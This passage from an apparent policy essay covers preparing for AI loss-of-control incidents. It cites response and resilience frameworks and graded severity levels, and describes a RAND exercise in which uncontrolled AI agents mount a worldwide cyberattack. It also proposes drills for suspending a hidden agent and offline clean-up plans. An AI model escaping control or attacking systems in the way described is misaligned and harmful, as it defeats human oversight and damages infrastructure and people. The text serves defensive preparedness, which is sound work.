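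Officials can prepare for an escape even if much of this hardware does not exist. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control but very little about what to do after one. He proposes a framework of response and resilience. Response means containing the system and neutralising the threat, with stronger steps for more severe incidents. Resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage.

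Graded steps help because incidents vary widely in severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish degrees of loss of control, including cases that people could contain only with great difficulty. An official whose only plan is for the worst case might hesitate to use it on a smaller incident, and so miss the chance to act while the system was still easy to contain.

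In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week of game time passed before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, with no known motive, were responsible. The rehearsal showed that one of the advisers' main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. An adviser who blamed a foreign government in the first week could have recommended retaliating against a country that was under attack from the same agents.

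The exercise was a discussion of an invented attack, so it provides little evidence about whether a real response would work. A practical drill would test more. Officials could tell a cloud company to find and suspend a harmless test agent hidden among its customers, then measure the time from the first call to the suspension.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also want developers to design security into their systems from the start, since an emergency plan can only use controls that exist. Such a plan should also work without the internet. If officials had shut down part of the network to contain an AI, they would have to organise the clean-up by other means, which they would need to have agreed on and practised beforehand.
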